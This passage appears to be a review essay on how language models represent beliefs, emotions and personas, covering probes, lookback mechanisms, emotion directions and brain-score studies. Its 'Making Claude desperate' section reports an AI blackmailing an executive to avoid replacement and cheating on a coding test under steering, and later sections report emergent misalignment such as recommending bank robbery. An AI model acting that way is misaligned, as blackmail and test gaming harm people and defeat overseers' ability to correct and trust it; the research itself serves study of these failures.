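A linear probe is deliberately weak, so that it can't work out the answer by itself. Li, Shi and Deng (2026), in *CoSToM*, used a much more powerful reader. One copy of a model processes a negotiation over food, water and firewood. The researchers take its activations at a single layer and insert them into a second copy of the same model, which answers questions about what the negotiators believe, want and intend. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the second copy's accuracy about one negotiator's desires depended on the layer:

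| Source of the activations | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The model answers directly | 39.8% |
| Layer 0 | 37.4% |
| Layer 2 | 40.8% |
| Layer 6 | 39.0% |
| Layer 10 | 22.4% |
| Layer 15 | 8.4% |
| Layer 24 | 2.4% |

Li and colleagues conclude that language models encode mental states mostly in their early layers, and they report that ordinary probes gave a similar pattern. But the layer 0 score suggests another explanation for the results. The network has barely begun to process the text at layer 0, yet the second copy does nearly as well with those activations as with activations from any later layer. They probably still contain the conversation in readable form, and the second copy, being a complete language model, can infer the desires itself. Scores could then decline at deeper layers because the conversation becomes harder for the second copy to read, even if the first copy still represents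 what the negotiators want.

Studies with linear probes tend to find characters' beliefs in later layers. Besides the evidence from middle-layer heads in Mistral, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested models that take in video as well as text in *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds*. They made short videos of two characters moving around three rooms, where a closed door stops a character from seeing what happens beyond it. Probes could read a character's belief from many heads between the middle and final layers, but not from the first layers. The results may disagree partly because the mental states differ. A negotiator often says outright that she needs firewood, but a model has to infer a character's false belief from who saw what.

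The rest of *CoSToM* examines the gap between encoding mental states and using them in negotiation. In one example, a model correctly says that its partner wants firewood, then offers water. Li and colleagues added small sets of weights to the early layers and trained them until the second copy could read the negotiators' mental states more accurately. They then had the second copy write replies from the improved activations. Human judges scored the replies to 100 negotiations from zero to one for theory-of-mind reasoning. Llama's average score rose from 0.165 to 0.485, compared with 0.31 when the researchers also trained every layer of the second copy.

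The researchers call their method steering, but it changes the model's weights by training on labelled beliefs, desires and intentions, so it is not the kind of intervention the causal claim needs. The improvement shows that such training can make a model negotiate better, but it is little evidence of how the original model wrote its replies.

### How Llama finds the coffee

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, proposed a complete algorithm for answering questions about beliefs and tested its steps in Llama-3-70B-Instruct. In a typical story, Bob fills a bottle with beer, then Carla fills a cup with coffee. The model is then asked what Carla believes the cup contains. If a character has no belief about a container's contents, the right answer is "unknown".

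According to Prakash and colleagues, the model first labels each character, container and drink by its order of appearance. Bob, the bottle and the beer each get a label meaning "first", and Carla, the cup and the coffee each get one meaning "second". The model then uses these labels, called ordering IDs, in a procedure called a lookback. It works a bit like a cloakroom, where the coat and its owner get tickets with the same number, and matching the numbers later finds the coat. In a lookback, one copy of a label (the address) stays next to information the model may need later (the payload). Another copy (the pointer) moves to the token where the model needs that information.

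Attention does the matching. If $r_s$ is the activation vector at an earlier token $s$ and $r_t$ is the one at the current token $t$, the weight that $t$ gives to $s$ is

$$\alpha_{t \to s} \propto \exp\!\left(\frac{(W_Q r_t)\cdot(W_K r_s)}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)$$

$W_Q$ and $W_K$ are learned matrices, and $d_k$ is the dimension of the vectors they produce. When a pointer in $r_t$ matches an address in $r_s$, the attention weight is large and the payload moves from $s$ to $t$.

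The model needs two lookbacks to answer the question about Carla. In the binding lookback, the labels for "Carla" and "cup" in the question match the labels stored at the word "coffee". This retrieves coffee's own label, "second drink". In the answer lookback, the model uses that label to fetch the word "coffee" itself. Prakash and colleagues located each stage in the network:

| Layers | Token | What the activations hold |
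|---|---|---|
| 20 to 34 | Characters and containers in the story | Their order labels |
| 33 to 38 | Each drink | Labels of its character and container, and its own label |
| 34 to 52 | Last token of the prompt | Label of the correct drink |
| After 56 | Last token of the prompt | The drink itself |

It makes sense for training to produce such a system, because the model processes the story before it gets the question, which could be about Bob, Carla, the cup or the bottle. Storing labels that it can match later takes less computation than preparing an answer to every possible question.

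The best evidence comes from copying an activation from one run of the model into another. In the original story, beer comes first and coffee second, and the correct answer is "coffee". The other story reverses the order of the characters and containers and uses new drinks, so the correct answer is "tea", which comes first. The researchers took the activation at the last token of the tea story and put it in the same place in the coffee story. If the activation held the word "tea", the model should answer "tea". If it held only the label "first drink", the model should look up the first drink in the coffee story and answer "beer".

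When the researchers made the swap between layers 34 and 52, the model consistently answered "beer", which is wrong for both questions. The tea story doesn't mention beer, so the word could not have come from the transplanted activation. After layer 56, the same swap produced "tea" in all 80 cases. The change from "beer" to "tea" is hard to explain without something very like a pointer.

The researchers also exchanged the labels of the characters and containers at their source in the story. This should change both the pointers and the addresses, so they should still match and the answer should stay the same. Holding the activations at the drinks fixed as well should mean that only the pointers change, so the model should name the other drink. The model's answers matched both predictions.

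So far, neither character knows what the other did. A harder version of the story adds that Bob can observe Carla's actions but Carla can't observe his, so Bob should now have a belief about her cup. Prakash and colleagues propose a visibility lookback, in which the model attaches a label to the sentence about observing and later uses it, when processing the question, to retrieve information about the observed character. They replaced activations from a story where Bob can't observe Carla with ones from a story where he can, and checked whether the model's answer changed from "unknown" to "coffee".

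Replacing the activations at the visibility sentence worked from layer 10 to 23, and replacing those at the question worked after layer 31. In between, neither replacement worked alone, but replacing both did. This fits a lookback, because changing only one side leaves a pointer and an address that don't match. The researchers speculate that the lookback retrieves the observed character's order label.

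The result may not extend to other stories, because each experiment used 80 cases built from templates. The researchers also kept only cases the model answered correctly, so the experiments describe how the model succeeds on these stories. Its errors may come from a different process.

The prompt also includes the rule that characters form beliefs only when they act or can observe an action, so the model doesn't have to supply that rule itself. The main experiments also can't show that pre-training alone produces the mechanism, because all three models analysed had been tuned to follow instructions. The untuned version of one of them, Qwen2.5-14B, scored 43 percent on stories with visibility, against 91 percent for the tuned version, though some of that gap may come from trouble following the instructions.

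In stories with three characters, the three models still succeeded when no character could observe another, and Qwen2.5-14B used the same binding and answer lookbacks. But none of the models could reliably solve the version in which a character could observe another.

### Belief tracking or bookkeeping

In the coffee story, "What does Carla believe the cup contains?" has the same answer as "What did Carla put in the cup?" A model could answer both by recording which character goes with which container and drink. Language models use similar labels in tasks that don't involve mental states. For example, in the work by Feng and colleagues that Chalmers discusses, a model has to store the fact that Greg lives in Italy. The binding and answer lookbacks are probably part of a general mechanism for tracking such associations.

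Unlike Sally, the characters in these stories also never have false beliefs. Each container gets one drink and keeps it, so a character either knows what is inside or has no belief about it. Prakash and colleagues studied false beliefs in a smaller set of experiments, using the dataset that Noor's story comes from. They found signs of the same lookbacks at similar layers, but they call the evidence preliminary.

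In those experiments, the directions in activation space that encoded the label for the correct answer were quite different from those in the coffee stories. A model may therefore use the same algorithm for both sets of stories but different representations, and a probe trained on one set might fail on the other. The transfer that Zhu and colleagues found was between questions about the same stories, so it doesn't show whether a probe would work across the two sets.

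The visibility lookback is a better candidate for belief tracking, because it determines whose actions a character knows about. But stories about machines can require the same kind of tracking. Suppose a café has a sensor on each pitcher and a screen showing what the sensor last registered. If the sensor misses the coworker's swap, the screen still shows "oat milk", which is an outdated record like Zaitchik's photograph.

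Prakash and colleagues don't report a control of this kind, but one would be easy to build. Researchers could take the average difference in activations between stories where the character misses the change and stories where she sees it. They would then add this difference to a story where Noor saw the swap, and to a matching story where the sensor registered it. Without the edit, every answer should be "almond milk". The predictions with the edit depend on what it changes:

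| What the edit changes | What Noor believes is in the pitcher | What the screen shows | What the pitcher contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person's belief | Oat milk | Almond milk | Almond milk |
| Any record that can go out of date | Oat milk | Oat milk | Almond milk |
| The record of the pitcher's contents | Oat milk | Oat milk | Oat milk |

Asking the model only about Noor couldn't distinguish these rows. An edit that only made the words "oat milk" more likely would produce the same answers as the bottom row, so it would also help to ask a question with an unrelated answer.

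The model could still represent Noor's belief if the result matched the middle row. A general system for out-of-date records could carry the information that she thinks it is oat milk, and the model could use that information to answer. This would meet the working standard if the representation also worked in new cases. But it would lack anything specific to minds, such as the fact that Noor, unlike the screen, will act on her belief.

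The control could also test whether the label is specific to belief. Noor might believe that the pitcher contains almond milk but want it to contain oat milk. The lookback experiments include only questions about what characters believe, so they don't show that the model links a character to a drink through a belief. If the same label links Noor to the milk she wants, the model must use something other than that label to distinguish believing from wanting.

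### Looking for units that respond to minds

Neuroscientists locate the theory-of-mind network in people by comparing brain activity during false-belief stories with activity during stories about outdated photographs. In 2025, Badr AlKhamissi and colleagues applied this method to language models, looking for units (individual numbers in a model's activations) that responded differently to the two kinds of story. *On Emergent Social World Models* (Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 2025 study used very few stories and found no strong evidence for theory-of-mind units.

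Tsvilodub and colleagues repeated the search with 1,400 items that GPT-5 generated from material used in earlier brain studies. They divided the items into four sets, covering false beliefs and desires, irony and deceit, economic games, and moral intentions. In one game, Nora means to offer Ben half of 20 euros, but a glitch changes her offer to one euro and he angrily rejects it. The target question is what Ben believes about the offer, and the control question is how much money he ends up with.

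The researchers used a t-test to compare each unit's activations on target and control items, and kept at most the top one percent of units. They then set those units' activations to zero and measured how much the model's accuracy fell. For comparison, they did the same to an equal number of units whose activations differed least between target and control items.

The researchers mainly wanted to know whether models use the same mechanisms for theory of mind and for pragmatics, which is working out what a speaker means beyond the literal words. Across 48 models, average accuracy on the two kinds of test had a correlation of 0.68, so the variation in one accounts for about 46 percent of the variation in the other. Theory-of-mind scores also predicted pragmatics scores better than scores on grammar and simple inference did. But the models ranged from half a billion to 72 billion parameters,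 and larger models do better on most difficult tests. The statistical analysis grouped the models into only three sizes, so general ability could still explain much of the correlation.

Setting units to zero tests the connection more directly. The researchers did this in 20 models. Their results, which I give as drops in accuracy on the regression's own scale with 95 percent intervals, were as follows:

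| Kind of test | Drop after removing theory-of-mind units | How much larger than after removing control units |
|---|---|---|
| Theory of mind | 0.25 (0.14 to 0.35) | 0.06 (0.02 to 0.11) |
| Pragmatics | 0.30 (0.20 to 0.39) | 0.07 (0.02 to 0.12) |

Removing the theory-of-mind units hurt both abilities more than removing the control units did. But the drops from removing the control units, calculated by subtracting the columns, were about three quarters as large. If the scale is log odds, as is usual for this kind of regression, removing the theory-of-mind units would lower an accuracy of 60 percent to about 54 percent, and removing the control units would lower it to about 55 percent. Setting any unit to zero can disrupt a network that normally keeps it at some other value, so part of the damage may be unrelated to what the units represent.

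The effect on grammar and simple inference was too uncertain to count as a drop, but it wasn't reliably smaller than the effect on pragmatics. The damage beyond that seen in the control came mainly from units found with the false-belief and economic-game items. Although the irony and deceit items are the closest to pragmatics, units found with them didn't have the predicted effect, which Tsvilodub and colleagues call puzzling.

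Word cues are a concern in this design as well. The researchers measured each unit just before the model's answer. In the game about Nora and Ben, the target question ends with "believes that" and the control question ends with "will now have". A unit that responds to the word "believes" would distinguish the two kinds of item very well, including in new stories with the same endings. Zeroing that unit would show the effect of losing information about the word. A closer control would ask what the screen "shows" about the offer and vary the verbs in both kinds of question.

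The researchers also tested whether removing the units affected entity tracking, which means keeping track of where objects are and what state they are in, with no minds involved. In the models they checked, accuracy on entity tracking fell about as much as accuracy on theory of mind and pragmatics, while the effect on other tasks was less consistent. We would expect this if the units do the general tracking of objects and their states that the coffee stories require. We would also expect it if some units track objects and others track beliefs, and removing all the units at once can't distinguish between these explanations.

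## How models represent users, emotions and personas

Noor and Carla are characters in test stories. A chatbot also has to respond to a real user, who states some facts about herself and leaves others to be inferred. It writes its own replies as a character, usually a helpful assistant. A model that learned to represent people by predicting text might use the same representations for fictional characters, users and the assistant.

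### Reading a user's age and education

In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) looked for representations of the user in LLaMa2Chat-13B, an open chatbot now several generations old. They had language models write thousands of conversations with users of a given age, gender, education or socioeconomic status, and trained linear probes to recover these attributes. For the "reading" probes, they added an unfinished sentence to each conversation, such as "I think the age of this user is", and recorded the activations at its last token. For the "control" probes, they used the activations at the last token of the user's message.

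They then pushed the model's activations along each probe's direction while it answered 30 questions per attribute, such as how to style hair for a formal event. Given a pair of answers, GPT-4 had to tell which had been pushed towards, for example, "adolescent" and which towards "older adult", so guessing would be right half the time.

| Attribute | Accuracy, reading probe | Accuracy, control probe | Successful pushes, reading probe | Successful pushes, control probe |
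|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 98% | 96% | 90% | 100% |
| Gender | 94% | 91% | 80% | 93% |
| Education | 96% | 93% | 87% | 100% |
| Socioeconomic status | 97% | 95% | 93% | 97% |

The control probes are better evidence that the model represents its user during an ordinary conversation. The added sentence in effect prompts the model for the user's age, so a reading probe may detect a guess that the model makes only because of that sentence. The control probes were also better at changing the model's answers, although they were slightly less accurate at predicting user attributes. As with Noor's beliefs, the direction that best predicts a label is not necessarily the one that most affects the output.

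These users were probably stereotypes, though, so real users would be a harder test. The instructions for writing the conversations asked for the user's gender to show, and GPT-4 may have relied on the same stereotypes to judge the answers.

None of the four attributes is a mental state, and one of the edits suggests the model wasn't reasoning about what its user wanted. After Chen and colleagues set the user's socioeconomic status to low, the chatbot stopped offering direct flights to Hawaii and said there weren't any. A travel agent who thought a customer was short of money might recommend a cheaper flight, but wouldn't deny that direct flights existed. The edit may just have made the model produce text associated with poorer people.

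A probe for a user's beliefs would have to detect that she thinks antibiotics cure flu, even though the model's other activations indicate that they don't. A probe for her goals would have to distinguish wanting a cheap flight from being poor. Emotions are closer to beliefs and goals than age or education are, because they are mental states, and researchers have studied them in much newer models.

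### Directions for 171 emotions

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, searched for representations of emotions in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words, from "afraid" to "worthless", without using the word itself or a direct synonym. They then averaged the model's activations over the stories for each emotion and subtracted the average for all emotions:

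$$v_e = \bar{a}_e - \frac{1}{171}\sum_{k=1}^{171} \bar{a}_k$$

Here $\bar{a}_e$ is the average activation for emotion $e$, and $v_e$ is the resulting direction. They also removed the main patterns of variation in a set of emotionally neutral dialogues, since those patterns might be unrelated to emotion.

Because the stories avoid the emotion words, the directions are less likely to detect single words than the units in the "believes that" study. Sofroniew and colleagues also tested prompts that differed only in a number. In one, a user feels great after taking either 1,000 or 8,000 milligrams of Tylenol. The higher dose, which is life-threatening, increased activation along the "terrified" direction, but only in later layers, where the model had combined the number with its context.

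The emotion directions are arranged much as psychologists would expect. Fear is close to anxiety, and joy points roughly away from sadness. The directions vary most along an axis from unpleasant to pleasant emotions, which has a correlation of 0.81 with people's ratings of how pleasant the same words are. The next axis corresponds to intensity, with a correlation of 0.66. Sofroniew and colleagues don't find this surprising, since much simpler vectors for the emotion words might be arranged the same way. The arrangement is therefore weak evidence about whether the model uses the directions to understand anyone.

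### Whose emotion is it?

A user who took 8,000 milligrams of Tylenol says she feels great, but the "terrified" direction became more active while the model was still processing her message. The direction can't have been tracking her feelings. Sofroniew and colleagues think it reflected the model's assessment of her situation.

At the start of a reply, the emotion directions mostly reflect the emotion the reply will express. In eight conversations where the user's emotion differed from the one a suitable reply would express, activations just before the reply correlated with those during it at 0.87, compared with 0.59 for activations at the end of the user's message.

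To separate the two speakers' emotions, the researchers generated dialogues between a person and an AI assistant and gave each speaker a random emotion. The model represented the current speaker's emotion along nearly the same directions whether the person or the assistant was speaking. It represented the other speaker's emotion along a second set of directions, almost perpendicular to the first. The same pattern appeared when the researchers renamed the speakers "Person 1" and "Person 2", so these directions seem to be tied to the roles of current speaker and other speaker. The researchers found no directions specific to Claude or its user, though they can't rule them out.

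The second set of directions is the best evidence here that a model represents what a user feels while it replies to her. But these directions also seem to include how the current speaker might react, so they may mix the user's anger, for example, with a calming response from the assistant.

The model also has to store information about emotions that aren't currently relevant. The researchers wrote 16 passages in which two people felt different emotions. When a passage referred back to the calm person, the "calm" direction became active again in the later layers. This resembles the lookbacks that retrieve a drink when the question mentions Carla, although the researchers didn't test for that mechanism here.

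Researchers also looked for a lasting record of each speaker's emotion that stayed active even when the speaker was hiding it or talking about something else. A probe trained to recognise 15 emotions was right 76 percent of the time for hidden emotions and 39 percent when the speaker was discussing a neutral topic, compared with 7 percent for guessing. But the passages in ordinary documents that activated the probe most had little discernible emotional content. The probe had probably learned peculiarities of the generated dialogues used to train it, so it fails the requirement that a representation hold up in new cases. The model may have no lasting record of this kind because it can retrieve the information from the earlier text when needed.

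### Making Claude desperate

Sofroniew and colleagues then pushed activations along the emotion directions. In one test, the model plays an assistant called Alex at a company. It discovers from emails that it is about to be replaced and that the executive in charge is having an affair. In another, it has to write code that adds up lists of numbers faster than is really possible, but it can cheat with a formula that happens to work for the lists in the test. The table shows the results for a push of 5 percent of the activations' typical size:

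| Push | Blackmails the executive | Cheats on the coding test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% |
| Towards "desperate" | 72% | 100% |
| Away from "desperate" | 0% | 0% |
| Towards "calm" | 0% | 0% |
| Away from "calm" | 66% | 100% |

The blackmail results come from an earlier version of Sonnet 4.5, because the final version too often recognised the scenario as a test. General damage to the network is unlikely to explain the results, since opposite pushes had opposite effects. The unpleasantness of an emotion can't explain them either, because pushes towards "happy" and "sad" both made blackmail less common. Under a strong push towards "angry", the model told the whole company about the affair, which gave up its leverage over the executive.

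These interventions show that the directions can cause changes in behaviour, but they leave open what the directions represent. The "desperate" direction also makes words such as "urgent" and "bankrupt" more likely, so it might represent an emergency rather than how anyone feels about it. Either would make drastic action more likely. Researchers could test which it represents by checking whether it activates on stories about people who stay calm in an emergency or on stories about people who despair over something trivial.

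The directions also gave broadly similar readings in the base model. Activations along them just before the assistant's reply correlated between the base and post-trained models at 0.83 for neutral prompts and 0.67 for emotionally difficult ones. Post-training made "brooding" and "gloomy" more active and "playful" and "spiteful" less active. The similarity suggests that the model learned most of the structure by predicting text, though the comparison assumes that the directions mean the same thing in both models.

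Sofroniew and colleagues call these patterns "functional emotions" and stress that they don't show that the model feels anything. The "afraid" direction is also not enough to represent somebody's fear, because a person is usually afraid of something in particular and the direction carries no information about what. To represent that fear, the model would have to link the emotion to a person and a proposition, as it would for a belief.

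### Moods from the psychology laboratory

Psychologists have tried to produce similar effects with prompts alone. *Inducing anxiety in large language models can induce bias* (2023) reported that some models became more biased as anxiety-inducing prompts got stronger. Ben-Zion, Witte and colleagues found in *Assessing and alleviating state anxiety in large language models* that traumatic stories raised the anxiety that GPT-4 reported, and that mindfulness exercises then lowered it, but not to its original level.

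A study by Magdalena Wekenborg, Jakob Kather and colleagues appeared in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2026, according to TU Dresden, their university. Euronews (2026) reports that they used prompts to induce fear, anxiety, anger, disgust, sadness, worry and stress in language models, and then tried to reverse these states. Wekenborg told Nautilus that the prompts came from experiments with people, and that the models rated how sad or disgusted they were on a numerical scale. A sadness prompt raised only the sadness rating. It also led models to complete sentences with more negative words, as sad people do. Both effects went away after standard mindfulness instructions, including one to sit calmly. GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick responded most strongly, and small models were harder to influence.

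Wekenborg accepts that a model might recognise the experiment and give the expected answers. Published psychology papers describe these procedures and their usual results, so a model could have learned that people choose negative words after a sadness induction. A simpler possible explanation is that text that starts sadly tends to stay sad, so a model that predicts text well should produce more negative words after a sad opening even if its training data never described the experiment.

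If the "sad" direction in a model's activations causes its bias toward negative words, suppressing that direction after the prompt should remove the bias. The model should still be able to describe what sad people do in such experiments. Together, these results would show that the bias depends on more than knowledge of the procedure. They wouldn't show that the model is in a mood, since the same direction is active when Claude reads about other people's sadness.

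### Personality traits and villains

Traits such as honesty or malice are supposed to be more stable than emotions, which change from one sentence to the next. In 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues at Anthropic introduced persona vectors, which are directions for such traits. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on post-training, explains the method, which starts from a description of a trait in ordinary language and takes the difference between the average activations in two contrasting groups as the vector. Adding a multiple of the vector during a conversation strengthens the trait, and subtracting one weakens it. Developers can also monitor activity along the vector to detect when a model is drifting towards the trait.

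Chen's team found vectors for evil, sycophancy and a tendency to make things up. Instructions and examples in a prompt shifted activations along these vectors, as did further training. This suggests that a model told to act like a villain and a model trained on bad behaviour change in partly the same way.

Jan Betley and colleagues found that GPT-4o, after fine-tuning on code with security holes, gave malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect known as "emergent misalignment". In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, OpenAI researchers Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) got the same effect from training on bad advice about health, law and car maintenance. When they asked the model trained on bad car advice for ways to make money quickly, its suggestions included robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme.

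To find out how fine-tuning had changed GPT-4o internally, researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks each activation down into a few features drawn from a very large set. They ranked 2.1 million features by how much more active each became after fine-tuning. They then pushed the original GPT-4o's activations along each of the top 1,000 features and kept the ten that most reliably caused misaligned answers. One of the most effective, which they named the "toxic persona" feature, is also active on quotations from morally questionable characters in pre-training text.

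Pushing the original model towards this feature caused misalignment, and pushing the fine-tuned models away from it suppressed misalignment. The second result shows that changing the feature can largely undo the effects of the fine-tuning. It is more informative than the first, because the researchers had chosen the ten features for their ability to cause misaligned answers. The name "persona" is an interpretation, based mainly on the passages that activate the feature. After the researchers rewarded OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini for bad answers, it sometimes referred to itself in its written reasoning as having a "bad boy" persona, which also supports this interpretation.

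In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) studied four open models and could make aligned ones misbehave in up to 62 percent of cases by adjusting a single feature. They then searched a million web documents for text connected to these features and found many stories about villains, domination and harmful agents. This is consistent with models learning about bad characters from fiction. To show that the stories are the source, researchers would have to train a model without them and see whether the features still appear.

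### One character out of many

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) combines these results into a general account of chatbots. Pre-training teaches a network to simulate many characters, including real people, fictional villains and AI systems. Post-training then selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. Marks and colleagues don't claim the idea is new, and credit Andreas's model of authors, among others.

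On this account, each training example is evidence about what kind of character the Assistant is. Training should update the network's probabilities for different characters by Bayes's theorem, as in the Moon-landing forum example.

Suppose the network starts with a 1 percent probability that the Assistant is malicious, and then trains on a reply containing insecure code. With invented numbers, what it should infer depends on whether the user asked for such code:

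| | User asks for ordinary code | User asks for insecure code |
|---|---|---|
| A helpful character writes insecure code | 1% | 90% |
| A malicious character writes insecure code | 50% | 90% |
| Probability of malice after the example | 34% | 1% |

The second column corresponds to a real experiment in which researchers changed the prompts so that the user explicitly requested insecure code. Training on the same code then no longer made models broadly misaligned. This result is some of the best evidence for the persona selection model, because it is hard to explain if the model just learns to produce bad code.

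Further evidence comes from the "Assistant Axis", a direction that Christina Lu and colleagues found in the activations of several models. The Assistant is at one end, near helpful human professionals, and pushing activations toward the other end seems to make a model stop identifying as an AI. The axis also exists in the base versions of these models, so post-training can't have created it.

These interventions show that models have directions that affect how the Assistant behaves, and that some of them exist before post-training. They don't show that the network infers a character by anything like the calculation in the table. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) considers a different explanation, that harmful fine-tuning damages a model's ability to keep its characters distinct. It proposes training a model on harmful examples while preserving the differences in how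 its other characters answer questionnaires. If the Assistant still turned malicious, that damage couldn't be necessary for the change.

It is also hard to say what behaviour would count against the persona selection model. Marks and colleagues cite a Claude model that described itself as wearing a navy blue blazer as evidence that the Assistant draws on human characters. When another Claude model worked out that 3 + 5 = 8 is correct, answered that it was incorrect and then corrected itself, they suggest this was a failed attempt to portray a consistent character. That may be right, but if humanlike behaviour supports the account and strange behaviour only shows the network's limits, behaviour alone can hardly refute it. They acknowledge that they don't know how complete the account is, or whether a chatbot has goals that don't belong to any character. They also warn that researchers may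 mostly find representations left over from pre-training because those are the easiest to interpret.

### Character or style?

A sceptic could accept the results of all the interventions and still deny that the directions represent characters. Villains, therapists and forum trolls each have a typical way of talking. A direction that makes text sound villainous would also make threats and criminal schemes more likely, because they often appear in that kind of text, even if the network didn't represent what a villain wants.

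Some of the evidence fits this reading well. The features that became more active in Vetter and colleagues' misaligned models included some for sarcasm. A sarcastic friend and a villain may write the same terrible advice, but only the villain means it. A model that treats them alike has learned what their writing has in common but not how their intentions differ.

Other results are harder to explain by style. Bad advice about car maintenance needn't sound villainous, yet training on it led GPT-4o to recommend robbing a bank. When Sofroniew and colleagues steered Claude towards "desperate", it cheated on the coding test without writing anything that sounded desperate. To cover this case, "style" would have to include choosing a dishonest solution, which is very close to what people mean by character. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports a test that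 separates persona from style, with random directions as a control, but notes that earlier work on activations had found the two entangled.

A more direct test would keep the words the same and change the speaker's intention. In one story, a sarcastic friend recommends a deadly mushroom, and in another, a poisoner recommends it in the same words. In both stories, someone then reaches for the mushroom. A model that represents the speaker's intention should predict that the friend will stop them and the poisoner will wait. Swapping the activations that encode the intention should swap those predictions.

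## What brain recordings show

A model might track what the friend and the poisoner intend but do it very differently from people. To compare a model with people more directly, researchers give both the same text and check whether the model's activations predict the people's brain activity. The predictions are often good, but most of the evidence comes from brain regions that process language, and people seem to use other regions to think about minds.

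### From activations to a brain score

Many of these studies use functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen in thousands of small volumes of the brain called voxels. fMRI is too slow to separate one word cleanly from the next, so researchers often analyse whole sentences. Magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures magnetic fields around the head, is fast enough to follow individual words.

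To link these recordings to a language model, researchers build an encoding model. They run the text through the language model and save its activations for each word or sentence. On one part of the data, they fit a regression that predicts the brain's responses from those activations, usually a ridge regression:

$$\hat W = \arg\min_W \; \lVert Y - XW \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert W \rVert^2$$

Each row of $X$ holds the activations for one sentence, and the same row of $Y$ holds the recorded responses to it. $W$ contains the weights, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty on large weights. Without this penalty, the regression could fit the noise, because there are often more activations per sentence than there are sentences.

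The researchers then predict the responses to text that they kept out of the regression, correlate these predictions with the real recordings, and divide by a noise ceiling:

$$\text{brain score} = \frac{\operatorname{corr}(Y_{\text{test}},\; X_{\text{test}}\hat W)}{\text{noise ceiling}}$$

The ceiling estimates how well any model could do, given that part of every recording is noise. AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *From Language to Cognition*, mostly estimated it by predicting one person's brain activity from everyone else's. If a model's predictions have a correlation of 0.2 with the recordings and the ceiling is 0.4, the brain score is 0.2 divided by 0.4, or 0.5. With a ceiling of 0.25, the same correlation gives a score of 0.8, so a high brain score doesn't necessarily mean that the predictions are close to the recordings.

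An encoding model works much like a probe whose labels come from a brain scanner. A good score shows that the language model's activations contain some of the information that shapes the brain's responses, but not that the language model uses it. The score also depends on the brain region. If a region doesn't respond to what Sally believes, whether the language model represents her belief doesn't affect the score there.

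In 2021 Martin Schrimpf and colleagues found that language models that predict words better also predict brain activity better. In 2022 Ariel Goldstein and colleagues found that brain activity tracks how surprising a word is to a language model, most strongly about 400 milliseconds after the word appears. Both results fit the idea that brains, like language models, constantly predict the next word. Zhou, Liu and colleagues review this work in *Divergences between Language Models and Human Brains* (2023) and cite Antonello and Huth's warning that a high correlation between models and brains doesn't mean they work on similar principles.

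### Brain scores level off early in training

AlKhamissi and colleagues studied what a model has to learn before it fits the brain well. They looked at the language network, a set of frontal and temporal regions in the left hemisphere that respond much more strongly to sentences than to lists of made-up words, music or arithmetic. They tested eight Pythia models, with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, at 34 points during training against five sets of brain recordings. For about the first 128 million tokens, the models fit the recordings about as well as untrained networks did. The fit then improved sharply, peaked at around 8 billion tokens, and levelled off or declined over the rest of the 300 billion training tokens.

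The researchers compared this curve with the models' progress on two groups of tests. One covered grammar, for instance by checking whether a model assigns a higher probability to the grammatical sentence in a pair. The other covered world knowledge and reasoning, including social reasoning. Grammar scores also levelled off early, at about 4 billion tokens, while the other scores kept rising, so brain scores followed grammar more closely. The relationship Schrimpf found between predicting words and predicting brain activity held only up to about 2 billion tokens. Later in training, the larger models that fitted the brain better tended to match human reading times less well.

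AlKhamissi and colleagues conclude that learning grammar drives the improvement in brain scores. Their data support this less strongly than they support the plateau, because any two quantities that rise early and then level off will appear related. Brain scores also began to rise before grammar scores did. The researchers suggest that all-or-nothing grammar tests hide gradual progress. This is plausible, but early improvement in something else, such as knowledge of common words, could produce the same curves.

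In the checkpoint study by Rivière and colleagues, Pythia models of every size stayed at chance on belief stories like the one about Sean's book. Models from this family therefore reached their best fit to the language network without learning to predict where a mistaken character would look. OLMo 2 7B learned this to some extent, but only after far more training than the Pythia models needed to reach their highest brain scores.

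AlKhamissi and colleagues also used only 128 units from each model, selecting those that respond more to sentences than to a control condition. Neuroscientists locate the language network in people the same way, so this allows a fair comparison between that network and the models' language units. But if a larger model kept information about characters' beliefs in other units, this method would probably miss it.

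### The language network and thinking about minds

The theory-of-mind network includes the right temporoparietal junction, a region above and behind the right ear. It responds strongly when people read about what somebody believes, and much less when they read about an outdated photograph. If the language network did the same kind of reasoning, a good fit to it might be evidence about how models represent minds.

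Shain, Paunov and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence of theory of mind reasoning in the human language network*, used fMRI data from 151 people to test whether the brain's language regions are involved in reasoning about mental states. Every core language region responded more strongly to stories about false beliefs than to control stories. But most of the difference came from the language of the stories, and it disappeared in a theory-of-mind task without words. Similarly, the units that Tsvilodub and colleagues found in language models might have responded to the phrase "believes that" instead of to beliefs. Researchers can use a silent film to rule out that explanation for a brain region, but they can't use this test on a model that only takes in text.

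*Differential Tracking of Linguistic vs. Mental State Content in Naturalistic Stimuli* measured whether activity in a brain region rose and fell together across 43 people as they heard or watched the same material, such as stories and films that lasted longer than a test question. Activity in the theory-of-mind network was synchronized across people during stories and dialogues about characters' mental states, and also during silent animations and films without speech. It was only weakly synchronized during an explanatory text with little about minds. Activity in the language network was more strongly synchronized when the material contained language.

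Brain damage can show what people are able to do without a region, which scans alone can't show because a region might be active during a task without being needed for it. AlKhamissi and colleagues cite a review by Siegal and Varley, which reports that people with damage confined to their language areas lose linguistic abilities but can still reason about other minds.

Together, these results undercut the inference that a model with a high brain score represents mental states. Two models that are equally good at language should fit the language network about equally well even if only one of them represents Sally's belief, so the score can't distinguish them. For the same reason, the early plateau in brain scores is not evidence that models stop learning about minds.

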